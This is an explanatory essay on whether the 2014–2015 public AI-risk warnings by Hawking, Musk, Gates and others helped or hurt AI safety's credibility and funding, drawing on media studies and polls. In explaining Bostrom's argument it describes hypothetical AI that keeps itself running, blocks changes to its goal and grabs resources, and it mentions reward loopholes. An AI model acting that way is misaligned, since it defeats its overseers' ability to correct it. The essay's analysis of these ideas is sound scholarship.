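# Did the dramatic AI risk warnings of 2014 and 2015 help or harm AI safety's credibility and funding?

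## The warnings of 2014 and 2015 and the field they concerned

Between May 2014 and January 2015, the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk, the Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates and other well-known figures in science and technology publicly warned that artificial intelligence (AI) might one day threaten human survival. Their warnings drew attention to AI safety, research on keeping AI systems, especially very capable future ones, from causing serious harm. In 2014 the field had only a handful of institutes, little money and few ties to university computer science.

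People still disagree about whether the warnings helped the field. Some credit them with bringing in donors and recruits. Others think that talk of demons and extinction made the subject look like science fiction and put off the AI researchers whose help it needed. Much of the disagreement is about credibility, meaning how seriously a given audience takes the field, which can differ between the public, AI researchers, donors and officials. The answer also depends on what would have happened if the famous speakers had kept quiet.

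### Nine months of warnings

Hawking and three co-authors published an article in The Independent on 1 May 2014, while *Transcendence*, a film with Johnny Depp as a rogue artificial intelligence, was in cinemas. They wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be "our worst mistake in history". Success in creating AI would be "the biggest event in human history", though it "might also be the last, unless we learn how to avoid the risks". The rest of the article was fairly measured. They expected huge benefits, perhaps even an end to war, disease and poverty. They discussed autonomous weapons and economic upheaval, then argued that AI's "long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all". They complained that hardly anyone did serious research on the matter outside four non-profit institutes.

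Stuart Russell, a computer science professor at Berkeley and co-author of a well-known AI textbook, was the only one of the four authors who worked in AI. Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek were physicists. The University of Cambridge (2014) noted a few days later that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), one of the four institutes recommended in the article. Tegmark was also president of another, the Future of Life Institute (FLI). The newspaper printed the authors' academic posts but not these ties, under a headline that named only Hawking.

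In July the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which became a bestseller, according to the chronology in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019). A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual tasks. Musk recommended the book on Twitter on 3 August and added, "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes" (Pasick, 2014, *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*). In a second tweet he hoped that humans were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control. Twitter users shared and favourited the "nukes" tweet thousands of times, *The Christian Science Monitor* reported (2014).

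Musk improvised his most notorious line on 24 October, when an audience member at an aerospace engineering symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked whether he planned to enter the AI business. According to the transcript in The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'*, Musk guessed that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat" and said that he increasingly favoured some regulatory oversight, "maybe at the national and international level". He then said that "with artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon", and described the man with the pentagram and the holy water who is sure he can control it, adding that it "doesn't work out". *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (Kedmey, 2014) also reported his support for oversight, in its last paragraph.

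The BBC broadcast its interview with Hawking on 2 December, the day he demonstrated new Intel software that helped him write faster. According to *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014), a news agency report in Space Daily, he called the existing "primitive forms" of AI very useful but warned that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He said it would redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, and humans, with their slow biological evolution, "couldn't compete and would be superseded".

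Gates was the calmest. In a Reddit question-and-answer session on 28 January 2015, which Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015) covered the same day, he wrote, "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence." He expected that machines would first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which should be positive if people managed it well, and that the worry would come a few decades later. The Week's *Bill Gates: Artificial Intelligence is a threat to humans* pointed out that only days earlier Eric Horvitz, a senior figure at Microsoft's research arm, had said he "fundamentally" did not believe AI presented any great risks.

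Most of the people who gave these warnings were famous, but few were AI researchers. Bostrom had written about the subject for more than a decade, but as a philosopher. Musk's closest link to the technology was an investment in Vicarious, a start-up that was trying to build human-level machine intelligence. Anyone who wanted to dismiss the warnings could point to the speakers' lack of credentials in AI, except in the case of Russell, who was an AI researcher.

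### The argument in the book, and what reached the headlines

None of these public statements explained why a machine would harm anyone. Bostrom's book did, and his explanation requires no malice in the machine.

One premise, which Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis, is that intelligence and goals vary independently, so a system could be brilliant at pursuing any goal. Another is that certain intermediate aims, which he called convergent instrumental goals, serve almost any final goal. A system will generally do better at its task if it acquires resources, improves its own abilities, stays in operation and prevents people from changing its goal. If the goal leaves out something humans need, the system will sacrifice what was left out, and will do so more thoroughly the more capable it is. Bostrom also argued that AI might advance very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond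 it, leaving little time to notice and fix the error. On this argument, an ordinary mistake in specifying a goal becomes an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

In August 2015, Open Philanthropy, the foundation that became the field's largest donor and is now called Coefficient Giving, published *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The report retells two of Bostrom's illustrations. In one, a factory AI with the goal of maximising paperclip production converts the Earth, and then much of the observable universe, into paperclips. In the other, an AI with the task of evaluating the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, turns the solar system into computing hardware, including the atoms of the people who wanted the answer. In both stories, the AI may know perfectly well what its makers meant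 and still pursue the goal they actually gave it.

Russell gave a mathematical version in November 2014. Suppose *n* variables describe the world and the system's objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* < *n*. An optimiser will often push the other *n − k* variables to extreme values, because it will accept any change in them for even a slight improvement in the objective. If one of those variables is, for example, the oxygen content of the air, the "optimal" solution kills everybody. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

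Open Philanthropy took the argument seriously but called it "highly speculative" and listed some of its weak points. Loss of control seems to require a system that acts as an agent across a very broad range of domains, and narrower systems might transform the world long before anyone built such a system. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014) raised a different objection in *The Myth Of AI*, a talk that Edge.org published in reaction to Musk and Hawking. He argued that if cheap assassination drones started killing people, it would hardly matter whether an AI or a gang of teenagers directed them, so policy should address the drones. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small Californian non-profit, thought this was like saying that humans rule the planet because of their hands. That reply weakens Lanier's general claim but doesn't answer his practical point about drones.

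Other critics on Edge.org disputed claims Bostrom had not made. The psychologist Steven Pinker asked why clever robots would want to depose their masters, and attributed the idea to "parochial alpha-male psychology". The physicist Lee Smolin took the argument to be only a prediction from Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) replied that the institute neither expected megalomaniac machines nor extrapolated from Moore's law. Its staff also did not think the danger was close. In a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists, the median estimates were a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070, and Bostrom put more weight on later years than they did. The case for starting early was that the problem looked hard enough to need decades of preparation.

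Journalists did garble the story. Pasick's headline changed Musk's "AI" to "robots". International Business Times' *Elon Musk: Artificial Intelligence 'Potentially More Dangerous Than Nukes'* described *Superintelligence* as a book that "involves a robot uprising". TechRadar headlined its report on the essay by Hawking and his colleagues *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control*, and The New Daily reported Gates's two or three mild sentences as *Gates warns of robot rise* (2015). But the speakers had left much unexplained. Hawking described an evolutionary contest that humans lose. Musk's demon story captures the overconfidence of people who think they can control what they summon, but a demon is malicious, and MIRI was trying to dispel the idea that dangerous AI would be. Someone who followed every warning that winter but never read *Superintelligence* could easily have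 missed that the worry was about badly specified goals.

### A few institutes and a bad memory

The four institutes that Hawking and his co-authors named were nearly the whole field. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded the oldest, MIRI, in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford dates from 2005. The astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up CSER at Cambridge in 2012, and FLI followed in 2014. Open Philanthropy put the annual budgets of MIRI and the Oxford institute at about $1 million each in 2015. Much of the early money came from Tallinn and the investor Peter Thiel. The early community overlapped heavily with transhumanism, a movement that hopes to remake human beings through technology. British tabloids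 had already greeted CSER with jokes about "Terminator studies", as Nerlich (2023) recalls in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, so Musk and Hawking's later warnings cannot explain all the ridicule about killer robots.

The people who worried about existential risk from AI mostly talked to one another and had little contact with mainstream AI research. When Open Philanthropy began looking into the subject, one of its main questions was why computer scientists had not engaged with the arguments. Russell had spoken of AI as both an opportunity and a threat since the 1990s, but in the words of Air Mail's *The View from Here*, "No one much listened." There was some engagement, however. The 2009 edition of his textbook discussed the idea of an intelligence explosion and cited Yudkowsky, and the main American association of AI researchers had run panels on the ethics of intelligent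 machines for about five years. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by building their own intellectual ecosystem, the people worried about existential risk escaped academia's drawbacks but may also have lost some of its strengths. They also had little to offer a working machine-learning researcher. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits a later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), with turning the philosophical concern into a technical agenda of five problems, such as systems that find loopholes in the reward they receive.

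AI researchers had their own reason to be wary of big claims about their subject. They remembered the AI winters, periods when disappointment with AI reduced its funding and damaged its reputation. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, describes two. Pioneers made confident predictions in the 1960s, but in 1973 the Lighthill report in Britain and a Defense Department study in the United States reached very negative conclusions, and funding fell sharply in both countries. Money returned in the early 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply rules written by human specialists. These programs often failed in situations their rules did not cover, and by the late 1980s a new winter had begun.

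Historians of the field do not fully agree on why the AI winter happened. *A brief history of AI* (2021) attributes it to media hype and false predictions by experts, and dates the first cuts to the late 1960s, after a critical American report on machine translation. *NLP Meets the World* (2025) reports a more complicated explanation from the computer scientist James Hendler, in which government cuts in the 1970s did delayed damage and AI researchers "disowned" expert systems that were succeeding in industry. Overpromising did the harm, and none of these accounts describes a winter caused by fear.

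Warnings about AI could only have led to an AI winter indirectly. A speaker who says AI may end humanity also implies that AI is about to become enormously powerful, and funders who believe this may later feel cheated. Lanier had roughly this in mind. The first harm he attributed to the "mythology" of AI, for which he held enthusiasts and alarmists alike responsible, was the cycle of overpromise, disappointment, reduced funding and "careers destroyed". The fear was reasonable in 2014, but no third winter came, so the warnings did not cause this particular harm.

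### Too many causes at once

If interest in AI safety and funding for it grew after 2014, the warnings are one of many possible explanations. Within about 18 months, the field also got a serious book from Oxford, a closed conference of experts in Puerto Rico followed by an open letter, a large gift from Musk, and a popular two-part series on the blog Wait But Why. Meanwhile, deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, was advancing fast.

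Deep learning is the hardest factor to separate from the warnings, because it may have produced both the warnings and the interest in AI safety. Russell observed in November 2014 that senior AI researchers had become noticeably more optimistic about their field than a few years earlier, and correspondingly more concerned about its risks. If he was right, AI safety would have grown somewhat even without the warnings.

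The other events were not independent of one another either. Musk's tweet promoted Bostrom's book, and MIRI thought that both his and Hawking's remarks drew heavily on it. Musk's concern did not come entirely from the book, since Lanier's editor at Edge.org cites a CNBC piece about Musk, Hawking and "fearing the machine" from 21 June, before the book was out. Tegmark co-wrote the May article and led the institute that organised the conference. Tallinn was a major donor to MIRI and a co-founder of both CSER and FLI, while Bostrom, according to CSER's *Elon Musk warns of dangers from artificial intelligence* (2014), sat on CSER's board. Because one small circle had a hand in the article, the book and the conference, any account of what the warnings did by themselves will be a bit artificial.

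Open Philanthropy's interest in the field predates the celebrities' warnings, so they did not create it. By its own account, staff of GiveWell, the charity evaluator it grew out of, talked with MIRI's predecessor in February 2011 and with Tallinn the same year. Its advisers met MIRI in 2013, and it interviewed Russell on 28 February 2014, two months before the article in The Independent. The celebrities may still have sped up its interest, possibly through the backlash they provoked. Open Philanthropy read the replies to Musk and Hawking on Edge.org as representative of the case against worrying and found such discussions unconvincing, so the backlash seems to have counted slightly in the field's favour with this donor.

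*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the doctoral thesis of the AI researcher Jan Leike, credits Yudkowsky and, "more importantly", Bostrom with bringing long-term safety concerns into the mainstream media. It says Bostrom's book gave the topic credibility because it was well researched and carefully written, and it cites Hawking and his co-authors as an example of the new attention. Leike was already working on the problem, so his account is better evidence of what insiders respected than of what persuaded outsiders.

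In a roughly comparable episode in 2000, Bill Joy, co-founder of Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might make humans an endangered species. The article was famous, but fourteen years later MIRI still said that "only a handful" of people worked on the safety of advanced AI. A striking warning from a prominent technologist was evidently not enough to build the field. Such a warning may still have been necessary in 2014, when there was also a book on the subject and AI was visibly improving.

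The table sets out what one would expect to find if the warnings helped or harmed the field with each audience.

| Audience | Evidence of help | Evidence of harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The public | More people know of the problem, can describe it roughly correctly and support work on it | People remember killer robots, and either laugh or conclude that nothing can be done |
| AI researchers | More of them study the problem or rate it as important, and some name the warnings as their reason | They cite the warnings as grounds for dismissing the subject, or avoid it to protect their careers |
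| Donors | New donors appear after May 2014 and mention the warnings; existing donors give sooner or give more | Donors stay away because the cause looks eccentric |
| Governments | Officials consult the field, fund it or adopt its proposals | Officials set the subject aside as science fiction, or prepare for the wrong danger |

Some findings are hard to classify as help or harm. A poll showing that more people fear AI is a success if the aim was public concern, but possibly a failure if what they fear is the Terminator. Funding for building AI is even harder to classify. Anyone who believes AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons has a reason to fund safety research, but may also see a reason to build AI before somebody less careful does.

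## Studies of news and social media coverage

Newspaper articles and tweets are dated, so researchers can use them to compare what people wrote about AI before and after the warnings. People at the time thought the warnings had an effect. In December 2014, the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) opened by saying that Musk's and Hawking's comments, along with Bostrom's book, had "the media buzzing". In August 2026, *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) still described the large-scale study of AI discourse as "relatively small", and few of the existing studies try to isolate the warnings' effect.

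### Thirty years of The New York Times

The longest record comes from Ethan Fast of Stanford and Eric Horvitz, the Microsoft researcher who had played down the risks of AI days before Gates expressed concern about them. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Fast and Horvitz collected all of the more than 3 million articles that The New York Times published between January 1986 and May 2016. They kept the more than 8,000 paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, read each paragraph and rated how closely it concerned AI and how optimistic it was. They also ticked any of 15 hopes and concerns that they found in it, such as better healthcare, lost jobs or humans losing control of powerful systems.

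The share of articles that mentioned AI began to rise sharply in late 2009, more than four years before Hawking and his co-authors published their article. Fast and Horvitz do not know why, but they point out that the rise followed the revival of neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar, California, where AI researchers had discussed the long-term future of their field. Horvitz co-chaired the panel behind that meeting. A 2009 article described computer scientists who were "impressed and alarmed" by recent advances and were debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. The warnings of 2014 therefore did not start the boom in coverage or introduce the newspaper's readers to the idea of losing control of AI, which people who worked in the field had raised five years earlier.

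Over the 30 years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one, and both kinds became more common after 2009. If the warnings hurt AI's reputation, the effect was not visible in this newspaper's overall balance by the spring of 2016. But the workers who rated the paragraphs agreed only 70% of the time on whether one was optimistic or pessimistic, so the measure could have missed a modest change in tone.

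Loss of control is the concern closest to the one Bostrom and Hawking raised. The share of AI articles that mentioned it more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of the study. But the whole 30-year collection contains only 231 mentions, fewer than eight a year on average, and that number depends on how one counts the workers' votes.

Fast and Horvitz labelled a paragraph with a concern if at least one of three workers ticked it. They chose this threshold because many of the concerns were rare. To compare thresholds, they checked for themselves which paragraphs expressed one concern, military applications. With one vote, precision (the share of labelled paragraphs that deserved the label) was 0.81 and recall (the share of deserving paragraphs that received it) was 1.00. Requiring two votes raised precision to 1.00 but cut recall to 0.59, and requiring three cut recall to 0.18.

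This was a reasonable choice, but the test's design guaranteed the recall of 1.00. Fast and Horvitz checked only paragraphs that at least one worker had flagged, so the test excluded any that all three workers missed. They acknowledge that true recall would be lower. They also didn't repeat the test for loss of control. If precision was about the same there, about 44 of the 231 loss-of-control labels are wrong. The upward trend would remain if the errors were spread evenly over the years, but the numbers are so small that a few articles can change the result for a whole year.

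The tripling is also measured from the 1980s rather than from 2014, and Fast and Horvitz did not test whether the trend changed when the warnings began. They did find some traces of the warnings. One article from 2015 explained what leads "people like Mr. Musk and Mr. Hawking to worry", and "doomsday" was among the keywords most associated with AI from 2010 to 2015, along with "driverless vehicles" and "start-ups". However, a keyword needed only two AI articles to qualify.

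Two other results bear on the fear that the warnings would make the field look silly or bring on another AI winter. The association between AI and the keyword "science fiction" peaked in the early 1990s, long before the warnings. Complaints that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988 and had declined since, despite a small recent rise, and many of the recent articles classified as making this complaint were about earlier disappointments.

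To check whether the trend was specific to one newspaper, Fast and Horvitz trained a classifier on their labelled paragraphs and ran it on every Reddit post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence. Discussion of losing control of AI rose similarly on Reddit. This makes it less likely that the trend merely reflected the newspaper editors' choices, although Reddit users also read the news, so the two sources are not fully independent.

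### Amplification without an accident

Neri and Cozman (2020) come closer to crediting the warnings themselves. In *The role of experts in the public perception of risk*, they used tweets from 2007 to 2018 to work out when people began to associate AI with risk, and which risks they had in mind. They found that people mostly pictured existential risk, and that this image became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014, the quarter of Musk's demon remark and Hawking's BBC interview. The article in The Independent and Musk's "nukes" tweet came earlier in the year, so if the dating is right, neither was enough to produce the change. Neri and Cozman attribute the change to experts who took public positions, "instead of actual disasters".

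Their explanation relies on the social amplification of risk, the process by which media, experts and institutions raise or lower public concern about a hazard. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) proposed the idea in *The Social Amplification of Risk* to explain why people sometimes react strongly to hazards that specialists consider minor. One of their examples was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. It released radiation that would probably kill nobody, yet it led to stricter regulation, reduced the operation of reactors worldwide and increased opposition to nuclear power. Conversely, people paid little attention to radon in their homes or to driving without a seat belt, though both dangers were significant and well documented.

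The process usually starts with an event, or with a report about one. News of it reaches what Kasperson and colleagues call amplification stations, which include scientists, journalists, activist groups, public agencies and a person's own friends and colleagues. Each station goes through seven steps:

1. It filters the incoming information and takes in only a fraction.
2. It decodes what is left.
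3. It draws inferences, often with mental shortcuts.
4. It attaches social values to the information, and so reaches a view on what ought to happen.
5. It compares its interpretation with those of its peers.
6. It forms an intention to tolerate the risk or to act against it.
7. It acts, alone or with others.

Each station also passes on its own version of the message, so concern can grow or shrink at each one. People's actions then have secondary effects, such as lost sales, political pressure, new regulation or suspicion of other technologies.

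The triggering event for AI in 2014 was a famous person's statement rather than an accident like Three Mile Island. Kasperson and colleagues had expected a message from an independent scientist or "a group of Nobel laureates" to attract attention and get past people's filters more easily, and they thought a prestigious source could make up for thin factual content, at least for a while. They also suspected that adding or removing symbols was the most powerful way to amplify a message. The 2014 warnings had both prestige and symbols, since Hawking's co-author Frank Wilczek was a Nobel laureate and Musk compared developing AI to summoning a demon with a pentagram and holy water.

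In January 2015 FLI published a mildly worded open letter on AI research. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) called it "not ominous at all" and accused CNET and BBC News of reporting it as a cause for alarm. The article also complained that reporters kept quoting the same two people from outside AI research, Musk and Hawking.

The account is plausible, but it is an interpretation of the timing. Neri and Cozman note that a network analysis would be needed to show how the message spread, which they leave to future work. They also count the founding of new companies and institutes among the secondary effects of the amplified risk, but tweets can't show why anyone founded a company.

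The framework doesn't supply the missing test. In *The social amplification of risk framework*, a review of research published since 2003, Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022) call it a framework, not a theory. They report the criticism that nobody can test it and that it is useful at most for describing cases afterwards. Readers can also easily mistake "amplification" for "exaggeration". A writer for the James Hutton Institute, a Scottish research centre, asks whether an amplified risk is supposed to have become "louder or riskier". For AI, researchers can safely claim only that the risk became "louder", because experts in 2014 had no agreed estimate of the danger against which to measure an exaggeration.

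Neri and Cozman's result also covers only talk of AI *risk*, a small part of all talk about AI. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019) used a manual reading of 300 tweets collected over three weeks in April and May 2019. Only 172 concerned artificial intelligence, partly because the search for "AI" also returned tweets about the basketball player Allen Iverson. Of the 172, 8 were about existential risk, 7 about oppression and discrimination, and 6 about economic inequality. The sample is tiny and falls just after Neri and Cozman's period, but it suggests that by 2019 people on Twitter raised existential risk about as often as discrimination or inequality, and that most tweets about AI mentioned none of the three.

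### What lay people and experts tweeted

If the warnings had soured AI researchers on the public conversation about their field, their tweets might show it. *Tweeting AI* (Manikonda and Kambhampati, 2017) compared tweets by general users and AI experts. The general group was 33,000 users who posted about 200,000 tweets in February 2017 under #ai, #artificialintelligence, #machinelearning or #bigdata. To find experts, Manikonda and Kambhampati started with 100 known specialists and worked outwards through the accounts those specialists followed, until they had 9,851. They then used a program that scores text by its emotional vocabulary.

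Both groups were much more positive than negative. Manikonda and Kambhampati conclude that the experts were more negative than the general users, and the experts did have a higher negative score (0.60 against 0.25). But the experts used more emotional words of every kind, and their positive score was also higher (3.25 against 0.82). Their ratio of positive to negative emotion was about 5.4, compared with about 3.3 for the general users, so they could equally be described as the more positive group.

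The largest share of the general users' AI tweets, 37%, concerned the effects of automation on the future, with words such as "jobs", "business" and "revolution". The experts wrote most about technical work, followed by conferences and talks. Manikonda and Kambhampati sorted all the tweets into six topics, none of which was about human extinction. The word "elon" appears in a topic about industrial applications, with "google", "facebook" and "selfdriving".

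Two years after the warnings, Twitter users who used AI hashtags were mainly discussing work and business. They were not typical of the public, however. Their most common occupations were manager, entrepreneur and consultant, which gave them reason to write about business. The study also covers only one month, so it cannot show whether either group had changed its mind since 2014.

### Physicists and entrepreneurs as authorities on AI

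Neri and Cozman call the people who spread the idea of existential risk "experts", but Vassilis Galanos, a sociologist of technology, thinks their expertise was in other fields. *Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) compiles a chronology of public statements made between 2014 and 2018 about AI as an existential threat. It traces statements by prestigious scientists and entrepreneurs from the press into government documents. Galanos concludes that these people shaped the debate although their knowledge of AI "remains questionable", and that AI specialists were largely absent from it.

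Galanos (2023), in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, defines an "expanding expert" as a scientist who uses the prestige gained in one domain to become a spokesperson in another. Earlier sociologists of expertise had mostly studied the relationship between specialists and lay people, and asked whether a lay person could become an expert, rather than how experts move between fields. Readers who know that Hawking was brilliant about black holes may not ask what he knew about machine learning.

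The description fits Hawking and Musk well, but not Russell, whom The Independent left out of its headline. His omission also shows why the absence of specialists from the press is hard to interpret. Specialists may have kept quiet, or reporters may have found them less interesting than a famous physicist, and a chronology of published statements would look the same either way.

In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos again describes Hawking and Musk as people with little or no knowledge of AI programming who popularised doomsday scenarios. But the talk also covers Geoffrey Hinton, one of the main developers of modern neural networks, as a commentator on existential risk in the media, so the worry can't now be attributed only to outsiders.

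Galanos's longer history places the warnings within a wave of attention to AI that had already begun. IBM's Watson program won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. A neural network's success at recognising images in 2012 made high expectations of AI more credible, and in 2013 two Oxford researchers, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, circulated an alarming estimate of how many jobs computers could take over. Galanos writes that this environment generated the talk of existential threat. This agrees with Fast and Horvitz's finding that coverage took off in 2009, and it means that the hype partly caused the warnings. Frey and Osborne's paper also gave journalists a separate reason to write anxiously about AI. Fast and Horvitz found that negative views of AI's effect on work had also increased sharply, which could have happened without Hawking or Musk.

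Galanos also suggests that the warnings may have worked as advertising. A marketing study by Berger, Sorensen and Rasmussen found that bad publicity can make people more likely to buy a product, particularly a little-known one, by making them aware that it exists. By analogy, stories about dangerous AI conveyed that AI was now powerful enough to be worth having. Galanos does not test this against sales or investment. If the analogy holds at all, it should hold more strongly for AI safety, which was far more obscure than AI in 2014.

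### Coverage in later years

Existential risk was not prominent in news coverage of AI for most of the decade after the warnings, which suggests that they did not permanently change how journalists write about AI. Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, studied five major American papers from 2009 to 2018 and found that business and technology were the dominant topics. A Reuters Institute article, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, cites a review by Saba Rebecca Brause and her co-authors of 30 studies, most of which found a strong increase in the volume of reporting, with "largely positive evaluations and economic framing".

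The studies disagree on tone. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) summarises two of them. Garvey and Maskal found mostly positive reporting between 1956 and 2018 in outlets including The New York Times, Reuters and CNBC. Nguyen and Hekman found an increasingly critical tone during the 2010s in The New York Times, The Guardian, *Wired* and *Gizmodo*. The different mix of outlets may explain part of the disagreement. Even if Nguyen and Hekman are right, their finding would not show that Musk and Hawking caused the change, because the risks they tracked were surveillance, biased data, cyber-attacks and disinformation. These are mostly problems of existing systems, and none featured much in the warnings of 2014.

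*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reports a massive increase in coverage of AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, including in outlets that had previously paid it little attention. Existential risk also returned to the news. Nerlich, writing on a University of Nottingham blog, searched a news database on 8 June 2023 for articles containing both "existential risk" and AI, and found more than 2,000. That day's news included a warning from an adviser to the British prime minister that AI could be powerful enough to kill many humans within two years. Because a new technology was in wide use and new people were giving the warnings, it is very hard to tell how much, if any, of this coverage resulted from the warnings of 2014.

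Even so, existential risk does not dominate news coverage. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, examined three leading American dailies and found that their tone was cautious and that they wrote more about everyday uses and current effects than about speculative futures. Articles were more positive when the only people discussing an AI tool were its developers or sellers. As with Hawking and Musk, the coverage depended heavily on whom journalists chose to quote.

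Musk compared AI to nuclear weapons in August 2014, and the comparison is still in use. A study described in the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* found comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons or climate impacts in all three newspapers it covered. But the nuclear comparison is an obvious one, and journalists could have made it without Musk.

The media that the warnings might have influenced also differ by country. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that the share of articles about each type of AI risk differed significantly between countries, except for privacy and security. Most of the evidence from around 2014 comes from American and British outlets and from Twitter, and readers elsewhere may have seen a different mix of concerns.

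### From coverage to belief, respect and money

Together, these studies make it likely that the warnings drew attention to existential risk and helped make it the danger people associated with AI for some years. It is much harder to conclude that the warnings changed anyone's mind. Kasperson and colleagues found that researchers who use the amplification framework put more effort into measuring media coverage than into clarifying how coverage influences people's views of a risk. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* similarly cautions that counting the frames in news stories does not establish causality.

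Part of the difficulty is that counting articles and tweets doesn't show how people reacted to them. An article that quotes Musk comparing AI to summoning a demon adds one to the count of articles about losing control of AI, whether readers worry, laugh or ignore it. Tweets that mock the idea and tweets that endorse it both associate AI with extinction. Coverage also doesn't show whether a headline led a donor to fund safety research or a computer scientist to avoid the subject.

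Galanos interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain, mostly between 2017 and 2019. They said hype could harm their research because people might expect, or fear, more than the specialists could deliver. Many also admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to convince investors and obtain funding.

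## Opinion polls of the public

The Monmouth University Polling Institute telephoned 1,005 American adults between 30 March and 2 April 2015, two months after Gates's comments and four after Hawking's BBC interview. Interviewers asked how worried they were that machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". Forty-four per cent were worried (16% very and 28% somewhat), and 55% were not (28% not too worried and 27% not worried at all). The interviewers had just asked about armed drones that pick their own targets and about machines in charge of nuclear plant safety, which may have pushed the worried share up a little.

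Worry about AI varied little with how much people had heard about recent developments in it. Of the 12% of the sample who had heard a lot, 44% were worried, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little and 47% of those who had heard nothing, who made up 35% of the sample. If the warnings had frightened people, those who followed AI news should have been the most worried. Those who had heard nothing probably did not get their worry from Musk or Hawking, and films or the question itself are likelier sources.

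Education confounds this comparison, however. College graduates were more likely than others to have heard a lot about AI, and they were much less likely to worry (28%, against 54% of people with a high school education or less). News of the warnings may therefore have raised worry among well-informed people by a few points without the raw figures showing it. The education gap also matters for the field's credibility, because donors, officials and AI researchers are mostly graduates, and about seven in ten graduates were not worried a few months after the warnings.

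Monmouth also repeated a question Cambridge Reports had asked Americans in 1987, about whether computers with artificial intelligence would do society more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. In 1987, 39% expected more harm, 20% more good and 29% equal amounts. In 2015 the figures were 42%, 11% and 43%. Monmouth fairly called this slightly more pessimistic, but the share who expected more harm barely grew. The bigger changes were a rough halving in the share who expected more good and a large rise in the share who expected equal amounts. The warnings came in the last of the 28 years between the two polls, so it would be rash to attribute even these changes to them.

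### The same questions in 2023

The Monmouth University Polling Institute (2023) telephoned 805 adults in late January 2023 and found that 55% were worried about AI's threat to human existence, 11 points more than in the first poll. The share who were very worried rose from 16% to 25%, and the share who were not at all worried fell from 27% to 16%. The second poll had a margin of error of 5.7 points, but sampling error would not readily explain the 11-point rise in overall worry.

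Americans had become more afraid of extinction, but almost nothing else about their general view of AI had changed. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good was 41%, down from 42% in 2015. In both polls, nearly three-quarters thought that machines able to think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy, and just over half thought such machines would hurt people's quality of life.

The share who had heard a lot about recent developments rose from 12% to 35%, and the share who had heard nothing fell from 35% to 13%. The figures don't support the conclusion that this greater awareness caused the rise in worry. If each awareness group had kept its 2015 level of worry and only the sizes of the groups had changed, about 43% of Americans would have been worried in 2023, practically the same as before. Worry must therefore have risen among people with similar levels of awareness. As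 in 2015, people who followed AI news closely worried about as much as everyone else.

ChatGPT is an obvious possible explanation for the rise. OpenAI had released it two months earlier, and 60% of Monmouth's respondents had heard of it or similar products. Some of the rise could also come from changes to the questionnaire. Before asking about human existence, the 2023 interviewers asked new questions about ChatGPT, students cheating with it, and a federal agency that would regulate AI as the government regulates drugs.

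To isolate the effect of the 2014 warnings, a pollster would have needed to ask about existential risk early in 2014 and again a year later, ideally recording who had come across the warnings. Monmouth first asked its question in April 2015, after all the famous speakers had given their warnings, and the 1987 question did not mention extinction. Monmouth's figures could be the same whether the warnings frightened an extra 15% of Americans that winter or nobody. Other surveys are of limited help because long-run, comparable opinion data on AI is rare, as Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of surveys, found mixed evidence even on whether people are more positive or negative about AI, and on how this may be changing.

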